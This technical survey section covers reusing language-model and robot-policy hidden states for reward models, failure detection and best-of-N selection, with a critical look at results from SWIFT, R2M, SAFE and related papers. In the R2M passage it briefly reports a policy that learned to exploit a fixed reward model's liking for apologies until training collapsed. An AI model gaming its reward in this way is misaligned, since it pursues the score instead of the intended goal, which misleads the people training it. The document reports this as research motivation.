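The clearest advantage of using features from a robot policy like π0.5 is that it takes less computation. The policy has already computed them before the reward head uses them, while DINOv2 would have to process every image separately.

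#### Using the probe to choose actions

Zhang and colleagues also used a probe to help π0.5 choose its actions, without retraining the policy:

1. The policy proposes 16 different sequences of actions.
2. The program tries the first five actions of each in the simulator, then restores the scene.
3. The probe scores the observation that each sequence leads to.
4. If any sequences complete the task, the program picks the one with the highest probe score. Otherwise, it adds the probe score to the simulator's own reward and picks the highest total.
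5. The robot carries out those five actions, and the process starts again.

The table shows success rates in percent on the three hardest tasks, with 300 episodes each for the first two and 150 for the third.

| Task | Policy's usual choice | Random proposal | Selected proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a plate | 26.7 | 33.7 | 44.3 |
| Putting wine on a rack | 35.7 | 36.0 | 44.0 |
| Opening the middle drawer | 38.7 | 37.3 | 39.3 |

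Selection helped on the plate and wine tasks but made almost no difference on the drawer task. The researchers left out two other tasks because π0.5 already succeeded on them at least 98% of the time.

Picking proposals at random accounts for 7 points of the roughly 18-point rise from 26.7% to 44.3%. The probe's share of the rest is unknown, because the selection rule also uses the simulator's success signal and reward, and no run used those without the probe. A real robot can't try 16 futures and then undo them. Even in simulation, selection lengthened an episode of the plate task from 22 seconds to about eight minutes.

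The probes also transferred poorly on other benchmarks. On RobotWin, a probe on π0.5's vision encoder reached an $R^2$ of 0.87 on known tasks but −0.85 on new ones, much worse than predicting the average every time. On CALVIN, the best OpenVLA features scored 0.30 on known tasks and 0.04 on new ones, so a reward head for a new task would probably need labels from that task.

*Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models* (2025) trains a model to predict how many steps remain until a robot succeeds, and derives a reward from that prediction. In one example, the prediction spreads over a wide range when the robot lets go of a peg too soon, then narrows again as the robot recovers.

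### SAFE: detecting failures on new tasks

*SAFE* (Gu et al., 2025) uses a robot policy's hidden states to warn that an attempt is about to fail. It combines the last layer's hidden states into one vector per step and trains a one- or two-layer network on vectors from successful and failed attempts. In the simpler version, the network gives each step a number between 0 and 1, and the running total is the failure score. Each attempt needs only one label, success or failure.

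The table shows how often a failed attempt scores higher than a successful one, so random guessing would give 0.5. The last column covers tasks the failure detector had not trained on.

| Policy and tasks | Known tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| π0-FAST, LIBERO | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| π0, LIBERO | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| π0, SimplerEnv | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| π0-FAST, real robot | 0.87 | 0.64 |

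LIBERO and SimplerEnv are both simulated benchmarks. LIBERO stops an attempt as soon as it succeeds, so failed attempts always last longest, and a detector could get a perfect score just by counting steps. Gu and colleagues prevented this by scoring all attempts at a task at the same step.

Transfer works fairly well in simulation but is weak on the real robot. The real-robot experiment had 13 tasks, with 30 successes and 30 failures each, and held out three tasks at a time. In simulation, a failing policy often freezes or moves the arm into strange positions, whatever the task. Gu and colleagues suspect that failures on the real robot were more varied, which made examples from one task less useful for another.

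The researchers got part of this result without training a network, when they scored each hidden state by whether it was closer to stored examples from successes or from failures. This method averaged 0.74 on new simulated tasks, compared with 0.78 for SAFE's simpler version. On new real-robot tasks, the scores were 0.60 and 0.64.

SAFE adds less than a millisecond per decision. Gu and colleagues did not test outside image encoders, so we can't tell from their results whether the policy's features are more accurate. The policy's features may have an advantage because they can reveal a problem inside the policy before anything visibly goes wrong. For π0-FAST in simulation, SAFE predicted 40% of failures after the first step.

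SAFE predicts whether this particular policy will fail, which is useful for a warning but awkward for a reward, because a person comparing two clips judges what the robot did. If the policy were trained on SAFE's score, it would learn to succeed in situations where it used to fail, and the old predictions would become wrong. SAFE would then need new labels even if the hidden states stayed fixed.

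*If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack* (Landeg and Tambe, 2026) avoids this problem by leaving the policy unchanged. When a small head on the policy's hidden states predicts failure, the robot arm retraces its recent path and the policy tries again. The head adds less than 1% to the policy's parameters, but training it took 8,000 to 20,000 recorded attempts per policy. On LIBERO's longest tasks, success rose from 61.0% to 68.4% for SmolVLA, from 85.3% to 92.4% for π0-FAST and from 94.7% to 96.3% for π0.5. Landeg and Tambe chose the settings using three of the five sets of test runs. On the other two, SmolVLA and π0-FAST gained about as much as they did overall, but π0.5 gained only 0.7 points.

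## How do language models reuse the policy's hidden states?

A language model that answers prompts is also a policy. Its observation is the prompt plus the text generated so far, its action is the next token, and a complete response is a trajectory segment. *Streaming Looking Ahead with Token-level Self-reward* (Zhang, Hong and Yu, 2025) adds two simplifications: the next observation is always the current text plus the chosen token, and only the finished response receives a reward.

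Labels can cover almost none of the possible segments. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are $128{,}000^{500}$, or about $10^{2554}$, different 500-token responses. Each response takes up only about 1 KB, less than a single Atari frame, but scoring it takes a lot of compute because the network that interprets the text has to be so large. A model with 8 billion weights performs roughly 8 billion multiplications per token, or about 4 trillion per response, over 2,000 times as many as ResNet-18 uses on a camera image.

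### The standard reward model

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual way to build a reward model. Developers copy a pretrained language model, usually the same one that the policy starts from, and add a linear head that turns the last layer's hidden state at the final token into a reward.

The head uses the final token's hidden state because each hidden state can depend only on its own token and earlier ones, so only the last can reflect the whole response. With hidden states of 4,096 numbers, the head has 4,097 weights. Training uses the Bradley-Terry loss and normally adjusts both the copied network and the head. OpenAI made this design widely known in 2022 with InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT.

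This reward model saves no computation, even though the policy already computed hidden states for each token while generating the response. The reward model that DeepMind's Interactive Agents Team copied from a policy doesn't save any either.

It isn't obvious which of those hidden states a reward head should use. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) took two trained reward models and applied each head's weights to the final token's hidden state after every layer. In Skywork-Reward, which has a standard head, the score gap between preferred and rejected responses first reached half its final size about 90% of the way through the 32 layers. In ArmoRM, which combines 19 objectives, this happened between 64% and 78% of the way through, with wide variation between pairs.

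The earlier layers may still contain the information, because the head's weights were fitted to the last layer. In *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) averaged each layer's hidden states in Llama-3.1-8B over all the tokens and reduced the result to 50 numbers. They then fitted a separate linear classifier for each layer to predict whether the model's answer to a maths problem was correct. Accuracy was about 80% at every layer, compared with about 50% for guessing, since the model solves roughly half of these problems.

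### SWIFT: a linear head on every layer

Guo and colleagues built a reward model, SWIFT, on this finding. They use it for best-of-N sampling, in which a language model writes several answers to a question and a reward model picks one. The policy's weights never change. SWIFT scores an answer as follows:

1. For each token, it joins the hidden states from all the layers into one long vector. With 32 layers of width 4,096, this vector has 131,072 numbers.
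2. One linear map turns the vector into two numbers, a reward $r_t$ and a raw gate value.
3. A sigmoid function squeezes the raw value into a gate $g_t$ between 0 and 1.
4. The score of the answer is the average reward, weighted by the gates:

$$R=\frac{\sum_t g_t r_t}{\sum_t g_t}$$

Suppose three tokens have rewards of 2, −1 and 3 and gates of 0.1, 0.9 and 0.5. The score is the weighted sum of the rewards, 0.8, divided by the sum of the gates, 1.5, which gives 0.53. A plain average would be 1.33, but the gates give most of the weight to the token with a reward of −1. The Preference Transformer also weights steps unequally, but it needs a transformer to compute the weights. SWIFT can use a linear map because the policy's own attention layers have already related each token to the earlier ones.

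The linear map has about 262,000 weights. (The paper's figure of 270,000 includes the embedding layer that comes before the other 32 layers.) The labels record whether each answer is correct, and training minimises the cross-entropy between these labels and the predicted probabilities. Guo and colleagues also tried a Bradley-Terry loss on pairs of correct and incorrect answers. It performed well, and sometimes better than cross-entropy, but they did not test SWIFT on human preferences.

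#### Accuracy

A separate SWIFT model was trained for each task and each of three language models, using 6,000 questions with eight answers each. The table shows how often the chosen answer was correct on 500 test questions, as a percentage averaged over the three language models and over choosing from 4, 16 and 64 answers. The first column gives the best of six ready-made reward models with about 7 to 13 billion weights. The second gives Eurus, one of those six, after further training on the same questions and answers as SWIFT.

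| Task | Best ready-made model | Eurus, trained further | SWIFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths (MATH) | 52.9 | 51.1 | 57.5 |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 85.4 | 88.4 | 89.0 |
| Multiple-choice algebra (AQuA-RAT) | 70.2 | 67.9 | 72.8 |
| Understanding code | 62.4 | 63.7 | 71.7 |
| Choosing how a passage continues | 73.8 | 77.8 | 80.8 |
| Keeping track of coin flips | 72.0 | 93.2 | 93.3 |

SWIFT has the highest average on every task, but the comparison in the first column is unfair because the ready-made models score text from any source, while each SWIFT model specialises in one task and one language model. The second column is fairer, and SWIFT's lead there is negligible for coin flips and small for school maths. Guo and colleagues trained Eurus with LoRA, which adjusts a network through a small set of extra weights, so Eurus might have had better results with full fine-tuning.

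SWIFT was also less prone to rating wrong answers highly. Ministral-8B got 56.6% of the algebra questions right with one answer each. Using the original Eurus to select from 64 answers lowered accuracy to 27.2%, because a larger set includes more wrong answers that Eurus rates highly. Using SWIFT instead raised accuracy to 78.0%.

#### Cost

Once the policy has computed its hidden states, SWIFT uses about 262,000 multiplications per token, roughly 27,000 times fewer than a reward model with 7 billion weights. Guo and colleagues measured reductions of several orders of magnitude in both time and computation.

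However, the hidden states are much larger than the text they replace. At two bytes per number, they take up 262 KB for one token and 131 MB for a 500-token answer, compared with 1 KB for the answer's text. This doesn't matter when SWIFT is in use, since it can process each token's hidden states as they appear and then discard them. But training goes through the data repeatedly, and storing the hidden states for 48,000 answers of that length would take about 6 TB.

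Most of this input is redundant, since each layer adds a correction to the previous layer's output. Using only four of Llama-3.1-8B's layers lowered the average on the three maths tasks only from 74.6% to 74.5%. It would also cut storage to about 16 MB per answer.

Some companies offer a model's logits, the scores it gives each possible next token, but not its hidden states. A version of SWIFT trained on logits scored 52.8% on MATH, about the same as the best ready-made reward model.

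### A reward channel inside the policy

SWIFT scores an answer only once it is finished. Zhang, Hong and Yu wanted a reward for every partial response, so that a model could look a few tokens ahead and drop a poor continuation before the user sees it. An ordinary reward model is too slow for this because it would have to run again for every continuation.

Their Reward Transformer gives the policy a second, narrower stream of hidden states, 256 numbers wide. At each layer, a small network combines the policy's hidden state $h_p$ with the reward channel's own state $h_r$:

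$$h_r^{\,j+1}=\text{Norm}\big(h_r^{\,j}+\text{FFN}([h_p^{\,j}:h_r^{\,j}])\big)$$

Here $[\,:\,]$ joins two vectors, FFN is the small network, and Norm rescales the result. A final linear layer uses the reward channel's last state to predict how good the finished response will be. Information flows only from the policy to the reward channel, so training the channel on a frozen policy leaves the policy's output unchanged. On Llama-3-8B, the channel adds 35.7 million weights, less than half a percent of the model's total.

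The policy writes five responses to each prompt, and ArmoRM scores them. The highest-scoring response is labeled as preferred to the lowest-scoring one. Training then applies the Bradley-Terry loss to the average of each response's token-level predictions.

During generation, the model writes two continuations of ten tokens, then two continuations of each of those. It keeps the first ten tokens of the branch with the best predicted reward and repeats the process. In theory, if the hardware processes the branches in parallel, looking two steps ahead only halves the speed.

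With a frozen policy, this search won 79.7% of comparisons against greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token. ArmoRM again judged the comparisons, so the result shows that the reward channel learned to predict ArmoRM's scores, but not that people would prefer the responses. A policy trained directly on the same pairs with DPO won 82.6% without the search and 89.4% with it.

Considering more alternatives at each step could make the responses worse, which Zhang, Hong and Yu attribute to errors in the predicted rewards.

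They also compared the reward channel with heads attached only to the policy's top layer. A four-layer head with 50.3 million weights predicted rewards less well than the reward channel, which had 35.7 million, and a single-layer head did worse still. Making the channel wider had little effect. They conclude that predicting rewards for partial responses requires information from all the layers. They did not try a linear map like SWIFT's, so it is unclear whether the channel's extra networks are necessary.

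### R2M: giving the reward model the policy's current states

SWIFT and the Reward Transformer avoid the moving-target problem when the policy is frozen. Huang and colleagues' R2M is for a policy that is still learning, and it treats the changes in the policy's hidden states as useful information.

Huang and colleagues give an example in which a fixed reward model had learned to score apologies highly, and the policy exploited this until training collapsed. They also found signs of this kind of exploitation in the policy's hidden states. The average similarity was 0.67 among responses that exploited the reward model and 0.75 among normal ones, but only 0.45 between the two groups.

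R2M keeps a separate reward model with 8 billion weights and adds a second source of information:

1. While the policy writes its responses, the program saves the last layer's hidden state for every token.
2. The reward model processes the text as usual and produces its final-token embedding $H$.
3. An attention layer uses $H$ to select relevant information from the policy's hidden states and produces a second embedding, $\hat H$.
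4. The reward head scores a mixture, $\omega H+(1-\omega)\hat H$. The weight $\omega$ starts at 1 and falls to a minimum of 0.6 or 0.7, depending on the experiment.
5. After each policy update, the program collects fresh hidden states and trains the attention layer and the reward head, while the rest of the reward model stays frozen.

The last step uses no new human labels. For each prompt, R2M treats the response with the highest current reward as preferred to the one with the lowest. A second term in the loss pushes the scores of responses to the same prompt further apart, because late in training the responses become more alike and their rewards get closer together.

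#### What the theorem assumes

Huang and colleagues support the design with two upper bounds on $\epsilon$, the average difference between the learned reward and the true one:

$$\epsilon_{\text{standard}}\le C+L\Delta,\qquad \epsilon_{\text{R2M}}\le \sqrt{1-\gamma}\;C+L\Delta$$

$\Delta$ measures how far the policy's responses have drifted from those at the start of training. $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, is the average cosine similarity between R2M's combined representation and an ideal one. With $\gamma=0.5$, the first term shrinks by 29%.

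The proof assumes that the representations have limited length and that small changes in them can cause only limited changes in the reward. It also assumes that drift is the only source of error for a reward model with the ideal representation. It allows the standard reward model to be wrong by the full amount $C$ just because that model lacks the policy's hidden states.

This makes the theorem weak evidence. A lower upper bound doesn't imply a lower error, and a good standard reward model's error could be far below its bound. The drift term $L\Delta$ is also identical in the two bounds, so for a given $\gamma$ the relative improvement in the bound gets smaller as drift increases, although Huang and colleagues say the benefit becomes more pronounced.

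#### Measured gains

The table shows the policy's win rates, in percent, when an AI judge compares its output with reference answers. The two chat columns are corrected for the judge's preference for long answers. All rows except the first use RLOO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares each response's reward with the average reward of other responses to the same prompt.

| Reward model during training | Qwen 3B, chat | Llama 8B, chat | Pythia 2.8B, summaries |
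|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 15.5 | 22.9 | 42.3 |
| Fixed | 21.9 | 28.4 | 75.3 |
| Trained further beforehand | 22.8 | 30.5 | 67.3 |
| Only the head updated | 23.2 | 31.0 | 66.9 |
| R2M without updates | 15.8 | 24.4 | 50.6 |
| R2M | 24.8 | 34.5 | 81.6 |

R2M does best in all three columns. Updating the head alone helps a little in chat but lowers the summary score by more than eight points, so learning from the reward model's own rankings does not reliably help. Without updates, R2M does worse than a fixed reward model because the new attention layer has not learned to use the policy's hidden states.

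The reward model also improved. On 1,024 held-out pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI-labelled preferences, its accuracy rose from 72.3% to 77.4% with Qwen as the policy and to 78.6% with Llama. The gain is surprising because the model trained on its own rankings, and Huang and colleagues attribute it to the extra information in the policy's hidden states. To test this, they replaced those states with random noise of the same mean and variance. The Llama policy's score fell from 34.5 to 25.4, below the 28.4 it reached with a fixed reward model.

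The noise test shows that the attention layer needs meaningful input, but it doesn't show that this input must come from the current policy. Hidden states from the reward model, or from the policy before training, might work equally well. The comparisons include neither, so the benefit of using the policy's hidden states as it trains is unproven.

R2M adds little computation because the policy's hidden states are already available and the attention layer has only about 34 million weights when both models have hidden states of 4,096 numbers. The 8-billion-weight reward model still has to process every response, which takes far more computation.

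### How large should the head be?

A linear head can only add up weighted features, so a slightly larger head may get more out of the same embedding. *BaseReward* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a vision-language model, and about 200,000 preference pairs. The table shows accuracy in percent on two sets of human preferences about responses to images. SiLU and tanh are nonlinear functions applied between the layers.

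| Layers in the head | Function between layers | VL-RewardBench | MM-RLHF-RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 71.2 | 87.1 |
| 2 | None | 71.7 | 90.0 |
| 2 | Tanh | 74.8 | 90.1 |
| 2 | SiLU | 76.5 | 92.9 |
| 3 | SiLU | 71.4 | 90.6 |
| 4 | SiLU | 69.1 | 88.2 |
| 5 | SiLU | 73.5 | 88.8 |

A two-layer head with SiLU did best on both benchmarks. *BaseReward* calls the single linear layer the worst choice, but the four-layer head scored lower on VL-RewardBench.

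The two linear layers in the second row have no activation function between them, so they can compute only what one linear layer can, yet they scored 2.9 points higher on MM-RLHF-RewardBench. Differences of that size can therefore come from the training process alone. The 5.3-point gain on VL-RewardBench from replacing one linear layer with two layers and SiLU is more convincing, but the irregular results for deeper heads make it hard to derive a general rule.

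The choice of head can matter more than whether the encoder is frozen. In *IntelliAsk*, Sharma, Vats and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model to judge questions that reviewers ask about scientific papers. Experts had marked 572 question-paper pairs yes or no on each of effort, use of evidence and grounding in the paper. The encoder was gpt-oss-20b, a language model with about 20 billion weights, and its hidden states for the last 50 output tokens were pooled into 2,880 numbers.

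With the encoder frozen, a standard dense head predicted 65% of the experts' marks correctly, and a small transformer head predicted 72%. Training the encoder too raised these figures only to 67% and 73%. A network of that size could learn little from so few labels, and a one-point difference could easily be chance. Training with the frozen encoder took less than 30 minutes on one GPU.

### Experiments on stored embeddings

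*Reusing Embeddings* recommends stored embeddings for research on reward models and tests how much they reduce accuracy. It uses responses to prompts from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless datasets, and Gemma-2B, a language model with about 2 billion weights, turns each response into an embedding of 2,048 numbers. A larger reward model supplies the preference labels, with errors added deliberately, so the results measure agreement with that model rather than with people.

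The small reward models are LightGBM, which combines many decision trees, and a three-layer network with under 600,000 weights. The researchers compared them with two language models trained on the text itself, GPT-2 and Gemma-2B, using LoRA for Gemma-2B. The table shows how long the models took to train on 10,000 samples and evaluate on 4,000.

| Reward model | Hardware | Time |
|---|---|---|
| LightGBM on embeddings | CPU | 8 seconds |
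| Three-layer network on embeddings | CPU | 28 seconds |
| GPT-2 | GPU | 15 minutes |
| Gemma-2B with LoRA | GPU | 79 minutes |

These times exclude computing the embeddings. *Reusing Embeddings* says this step takes no extra computation because a language model already produces hidden states as it generates text. That is true only if the same model writes and encodes the response. In the experiments, Gemma-2B also encoded responses written by Gemma-7B and LLaMA3-8B, which requires a separate pass through Gemma-2B.

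The small models did better than GPT-2 in every setting. Their results against Gemma-2B depended on the task and the labels:

- On Harmless prompts, they consistently matched it.
- On Helpful prompts, they fell behind as labels became more plentiful and more accurate.
- With few labels, or with error rates around 45%, they did as well or better.

When labels are scarce or noisy, a fixed embedding helps keep the reward model from fitting mistakes in the labels. With 10,000 fairly clean labels, Gemma-2B could adjust its features to the task, which a small model trained on stored embeddings cannot do.

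Stored embeddings save even more time in evaluation. One common test is to pick the best of 500 responses to each of 2,000 prompts. Running it for three language models on two datasets requires scoring 6 million responses, which takes a reward model with 2 billion weights more than 100 GPU hours. With stored embeddings, scoring each million responses takes about a minute, though their embeddings occupy 8 GB at four bytes per number.

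At this speed, the researchers could train and evaluate 12,000 reward models in 22 hours on one CPU server. They did so to check earlier claims that averaging an ensemble makes rewards harder to exploit. Averaging ten models improved the choice of responses, but the benefit shrank even when only about 5% of the labels were wrong. Such a study is practical because the responses are fixed in advance. But a policy in training keeps generating new responses, and the encoder must process each one before a small reward model can score it.

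## What does compression lose, and does further training of the encoder repair it?

An encoder throws away most of the numbers in an observation, and sometimes it throws away something that matters to the judge. Take the robot that carries a glass of water across a kitchen. Suppose the true reward for a step is 0.8 while the floor is dry and −0.4 when the robot has just spilled some water, but the encoder gives both observations the same embedding. Every reward head then gives both the same reward, $c$. For any two observations $x$ and $x'$ that share an embedding,

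$$|r^*(x)-c|+|c-r^*(x')|\;\ge\;|r^*(x)-r^*(x')|.$$

The two errors add up to at least the true difference, so at least one is half that difference or more. Here the difference is 1.2, so the best choice is $c=0.2$, which is wrong by 0.6 in both cases.

The rarer observation usually has the larger error. If nine in ten training steps show a dry floor, least squares gives the average, 0.68, which is off by 0.12 on a dry floor and by 1.08 after a spill.

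More labels don't help. Suppose two segments are identical except that one contains a single spill step. The reward model gives each a 50% chance of being preferred, for a loss of 0.69 per label. People who follow the Bradley-Terry formula would pick the segment without the spill 77% of the time, and a model that predicted this rate would have an average loss of 0.54. The difference of 0.15 stays the same regardless of how many labels are collected.

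Nearly identical embeddings cause a milder version of the problem. If two embeddings are a distance $\varepsilon$ apart and a linear head's weights have length $B$, the rewards it gives them differ by at most $B\varepsilon$. At a distance of 0.01, the weights must have length 120 or more to reproduce a reward difference of 1.2. With weights that large, a change in lighting that moves the embedding by 0.01 could also change the reward by 1.2.

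### Averaging over time loses the order of events

A video of a drawer opening shows it closing when played backwards. Suppose three frames have the embeddings (1, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1). Their average is (0.67, 1) in either order, so a head that receives only the average gives both videos the same score, however many layers it has. PreferenceEKF averages its image embeddings this way, so it would lose the order of the frames even with a perfect encoder.

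Adding up per-step rewards also ignores order, but this does less harm when each step contains some motion, as with stacked frames or joint velocities. Yang and colleagues average the step embeddings of each segment in their 2026 method for predicting which observations an agent will reach. The observations in their walking tasks include velocities, so a reversed walk would look different at every step.

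Averaging a segment's steps before the reward head also loses more information than scoring each step and adding up the rewards. For example, speeds of 0 and 2 have the same average as speeds of 1 and 1, so a head that receives only the average must score both pairs the same. A nonlinear head that scores each step can penalise the speed of 2.

Storing the last embedding minus the first alongside the average keeps some of the order with little overhead. In the drawer example, that difference is (0, 1) forwards and (0, −1) backwards. A recurrent network or transformer can keep more of the order but has more weights to fit.

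### The representation-rationalizability tradeoff

Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) argue in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* that a richer embedding is not always better, because it can expose disagreements that no reward can fit. They write about prompts and responses, but their reasoning also applies to segments whose reward depends only on an embedding.

Suppose three equally large groups of people rank three responses A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two thirds of people prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. This is a Condorcet cycle, after the eighteenth-century theorist of voting. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a win rate of two thirds needs a reward gap of $\ln 2$, or 0.69. The three gaps around the cycle would have to add up to 2.08, but for any reward they add up to zero:

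$$(r_A-r_B)+(r_B-r_C)+(r_C-r_A)=0.$$

A set of win rates is rationalizable if a single reward reproduces all of them, and this set isn't.

Dong and colleagues split a reward model's loss into two parts. Let $\bar p$ be the pooled win rate for a pair, averaged over everyone who gives labels. Let $\tilde p$ be the average of $\bar p$ over all pairs that look the same to the reward model because their embeddings match, and let $\hat P$ be the reward model's prediction. Then the excess loss, meaning the loss beyond that of a model that knows every $\bar p$, is exactly

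$$\underbrace{\mathbb E\,\mathrm{KL}(\bar p\,\|\,\tilde p)}_{\text{embedding loss}}+\underbrace{\mathbb E\,\mathrm{KL}(\tilde p\,\|\,\hat P)}_{\text{agreement cost}}.$$

Here $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$ is the extra cross-entropy from predicting $q$ when the true rate is $p$. The split is exact because $\hat P$ is the same for all pairs with matching embeddings, so only their average win rate affects how well $\hat P$ fits. For the dry and spilled segments, $\bar p$ is 0.77 and $\tilde p$ is 0.5. The 0.15 that no label could remove is embedding loss.

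#### The main theorem

The theorem gives a minimum for the excess loss:

$$\text{excess loss}\;\ge\;2e+\tfrac12\,\ell_\delta^2\,\bar P^{\delta}.$$

The first term uses $e$, the average squared difference between $\bar p$ and $\tilde p$. The second uses $\bar P^\delta$, the probability that three random responses form a cycle in which each winner is preferred with probability at least $1/2 + \delta$, with less weight on cycles that contain a lopsided comparison. $\ell_\delta$ is the reward gap that corresponds to a preference probability of $1/2 + \delta$.

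The proof assumes that each person's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, though different people can have different rewards. It also assumes that the reward model's predictions are never more extreme than $\tilde p$. To compare embeddings of different sizes, Dong and colleagues add a nesting assumption, which is that a larger embedding keeps every distinction a smaller one makes. Under that assumption, $e$ cannot rise as the embedding grows, and a lower bound on the cycle term cannot fall.

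The total doesn't necessarily get worse, because a head on the larger of two nested embeddings can ignore the new distinctions and reproduce any reward that was possible with the smaller one. If the head is flexible and training fits it fully, a larger embedding can't raise the lowest possible loss.

The paper's three-response example shows this with two embeddings, one that merges A with C and one that keeps all three responses apart. With either embedding, the best reward is the same for every response, and the excess loss is 0.057 for each pair of different responses. This excess is entirely embedding loss under the merged embedding and entirely agreement cost under the finer one.

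Dong and colleagues tested the idea on synthetic data and on preferences about jokes, sushi and chatbot replies. As the embedding grew, embedding loss fell and agreement cost rose, and their total was often lowest at an intermediate size. A fully fitted head shouldn't produce that rise, so one possible explanation is that the scores, which they fitted by gradient descent with shrinking steps, were not fully fitted.

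The decomposition is more useful for choosing an embedding than the claim that a middle size is best. Merging two responses hides disagreement about them without resolving it. If disagreements between people produce cyclic preferences, using separate heads for groups with different tastes, as in PREC, addresses the cause. A smaller embedding can still perform better when labels are scarce, because the head has fewer parameters to estimate. This can be tested on held-out comparisons.

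### Freezing the encoder or training it further

If a frozen encoder gives two inputs the same embedding, no reward head trained on that embedding can score them differently. A new head is enough when the embedding contains the relevant differences but gives them too little weight, as with RAPL's image features. The spill is missing from the embedding, so recovering it requires another input to the reward model or a change to the encoder.

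Fine-tuning makes that change, but it can damage features that worked well outside the labelled data. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) explains how, using a network with two linear layers. To see the mechanism in a smaller version, let the true reward be $x_1+x_2$, and let the encoder produce the single feature $h=b_1x_1+b_2x_2$ with $b_1=b_2=1$. The predicted reward is $v\,h$, so the features are already perfect and the head only has to learn $v=1$.

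Now suppose that $x_2$ is zero in all the training data:

- Training only the head gives $v=1$, which is right for every input, including those with a nonzero $x_2$.
- Training everything from $v=0$ changes $v$ and $b_1$ together until $v\,b_1=1$. With small steps, they stop at $v=0.79$ and $b_1=1.27$. No training input involves $b_2$, so it stays at 1, and the model gives $x_2$ a weight of 0.79.
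- Starting from a random head of $v=2$ gives $x_2$ a weight of 1.82.
- Training the head first and then everything changes nothing in the second stage, because the error is already zero.

All four fit the training data perfectly. The damage occurs because the features change for familiar inputs but not for unfamiliar ones, so a single head no longer suits both.

Kumar and colleagues tested the prediction on image classification, for example by training on sketches and testing on photographs and paintings. The table shows average accuracy in percent.

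| What they trained | Images like the training data | Different images |
|---|---|---|
| Head only | 82.9 | 66.2 |
| Whole network | 85.1 | 59.3 |
| Head first, then whole network | 85.7 | 68.9 |

Early stopping didn't remove the problem. Full fine-tuning reached 61.3% and training the head alone reached 67.1%, even when the stopping point was chosen using the different images. Full fine-tuning did better on the two test sets that closely imitated the training data, and it can also do better when the pretrained features are weaker. The direct evidence for the mechanism is weaker, because on one set of animal photographs, fine-tuning moved the features of familiar images only about 13% further than those of unfamiliar ones. Training the head before fine-tuning made both movements far smaller.

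#### Language reward models give a different answer

Preference data can reverse the ranking of frozen and fine-tuned encoders. In *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024) trained reward models built on Gemma-2B with 400,000 or 40,000 comparisons from the Unified-Feedback dataset. They tested the models on held-out comparisons from Unified-Feedback and on two other datasets, HHH-Alignment and MT-Bench.

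Their method, GRM, keeps the language model's original output layer next to the new reward head. Both use the same hidden states, and training minimises

$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal L_{\text{reward}}+\alpha\,\mathcal L_{\text{text}}.$$

In its simplest version, the text loss trains the model to give the preferred response a high probability. The hidden states therefore have to stay useful for generating text while training on the labels adapts them to preferences. The table shows accuracy in percent.

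| Method | Labels | Unified-Feedback | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen encoder | 400,000 | 63.8 | 66.4 | 69.5 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 400,000 | 72.1 | 73.4 | 71.2 |
| Three fine-tuned models | 400,000 | 72.8 | 76.8 | 73.7 |
| GRM | 400,000 | 73.2 | 79.8 | 73.4 |
| Frozen encoder | 40,000 | 63.9 | 68.6 | 68.2 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 40,000 | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 |
| Three fine-tuned models | 40,000 | 69.9 | 72.2 | 71.1 |
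| GRM | 40,000 | 71.5 | 78.7 | 73.0 |

The frozen encoder did worst everywhere, including on the two unfamiliar datasets. On Unified-Feedback, ten times as many labels made no difference to its performance, so the problem was not a shortage of labels. Either the hidden states lacked the necessary information or the nonlinear head couldn't extract it.

This doesn't contradict Kumar and colleagues, whose argument applies only when the features already suit the task. A language model learns its features by predicting text, and those features may not capture what makes one response better than another. The GRM results are consistent with their other point, that uncontrolled fine-tuning loses some of what the model learned in pretraining. With 40,000 labels, the text loss adds 8.4 points on HHH-Alignment but only 2.7 on the dataset the labels came from.

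An auxiliary loss can also use the comparisons more directly. *Learning Goal-Conditioned Representations for Language Reward Models* (Nath, Slack and colleagues, 2024) trains the hidden state at one point in a preferred response to be closer to the state at a later point in the same response and further from states in a rejected one. This raised accuracy by 2.3% on the Helpful and Harmless data, and it raised the probability of scoring a correct maths solution above an incorrect one by up to 0.09.

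#### A case where the frozen features were the limit

The 2026 method of Yang and colleagues for simulated robots offers a rare way to separate the effect of poor features from that of scarce labels. During fine-tuning, the method alternates between updates on unlabelled experience, using the original self-supervised loss, and updates on preference labels. The self-supervised loss plays the same role as GRM's text loss. With 2,000 labels, fine-tuning raised the average score on the four-legged robot from 663 to 847.

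The frozen networks also received the true reward for 10,000 steps, a much richer signal than preferences. They scored 562 on the four-legged robot, while the fine-tuned networks reached 826 with preferences over the same number of steps, so better feedback alone would not have closed that gap. On the two-legged walker, however, the frozen networks with true rewards scored 720 and the fine-tuned ones 699, so the features seem to have been good enough for that task. Fine-tuning also retrains the policy, so it is hard to attribute the whole gain to the encoder.

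### How much of the network to train

LoRA trains a small set of added weights, a middle option between freezing the encoder and fine-tuning all of it. *Less is Enough* (2026) found that, for reward models, LoRA consistently outperformed training only the head.

It is less clear whether LoRA or full fine-tuning works better. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) trained classifiers to recognise unsafe prompts, a related task with a similar architecture. Full fine-tuning beat LoRA by 2.1 to 2.8 points in three comparisons on familiar data, but the two performed equally well when the model also learned to write a reason after its verdict. *Tiny Reward Models* (2025) found that DoRA, a variant of LoRA, did significantly better than full fine-tuning on reasoning tasks, using models with only 150 to 400 million weights.

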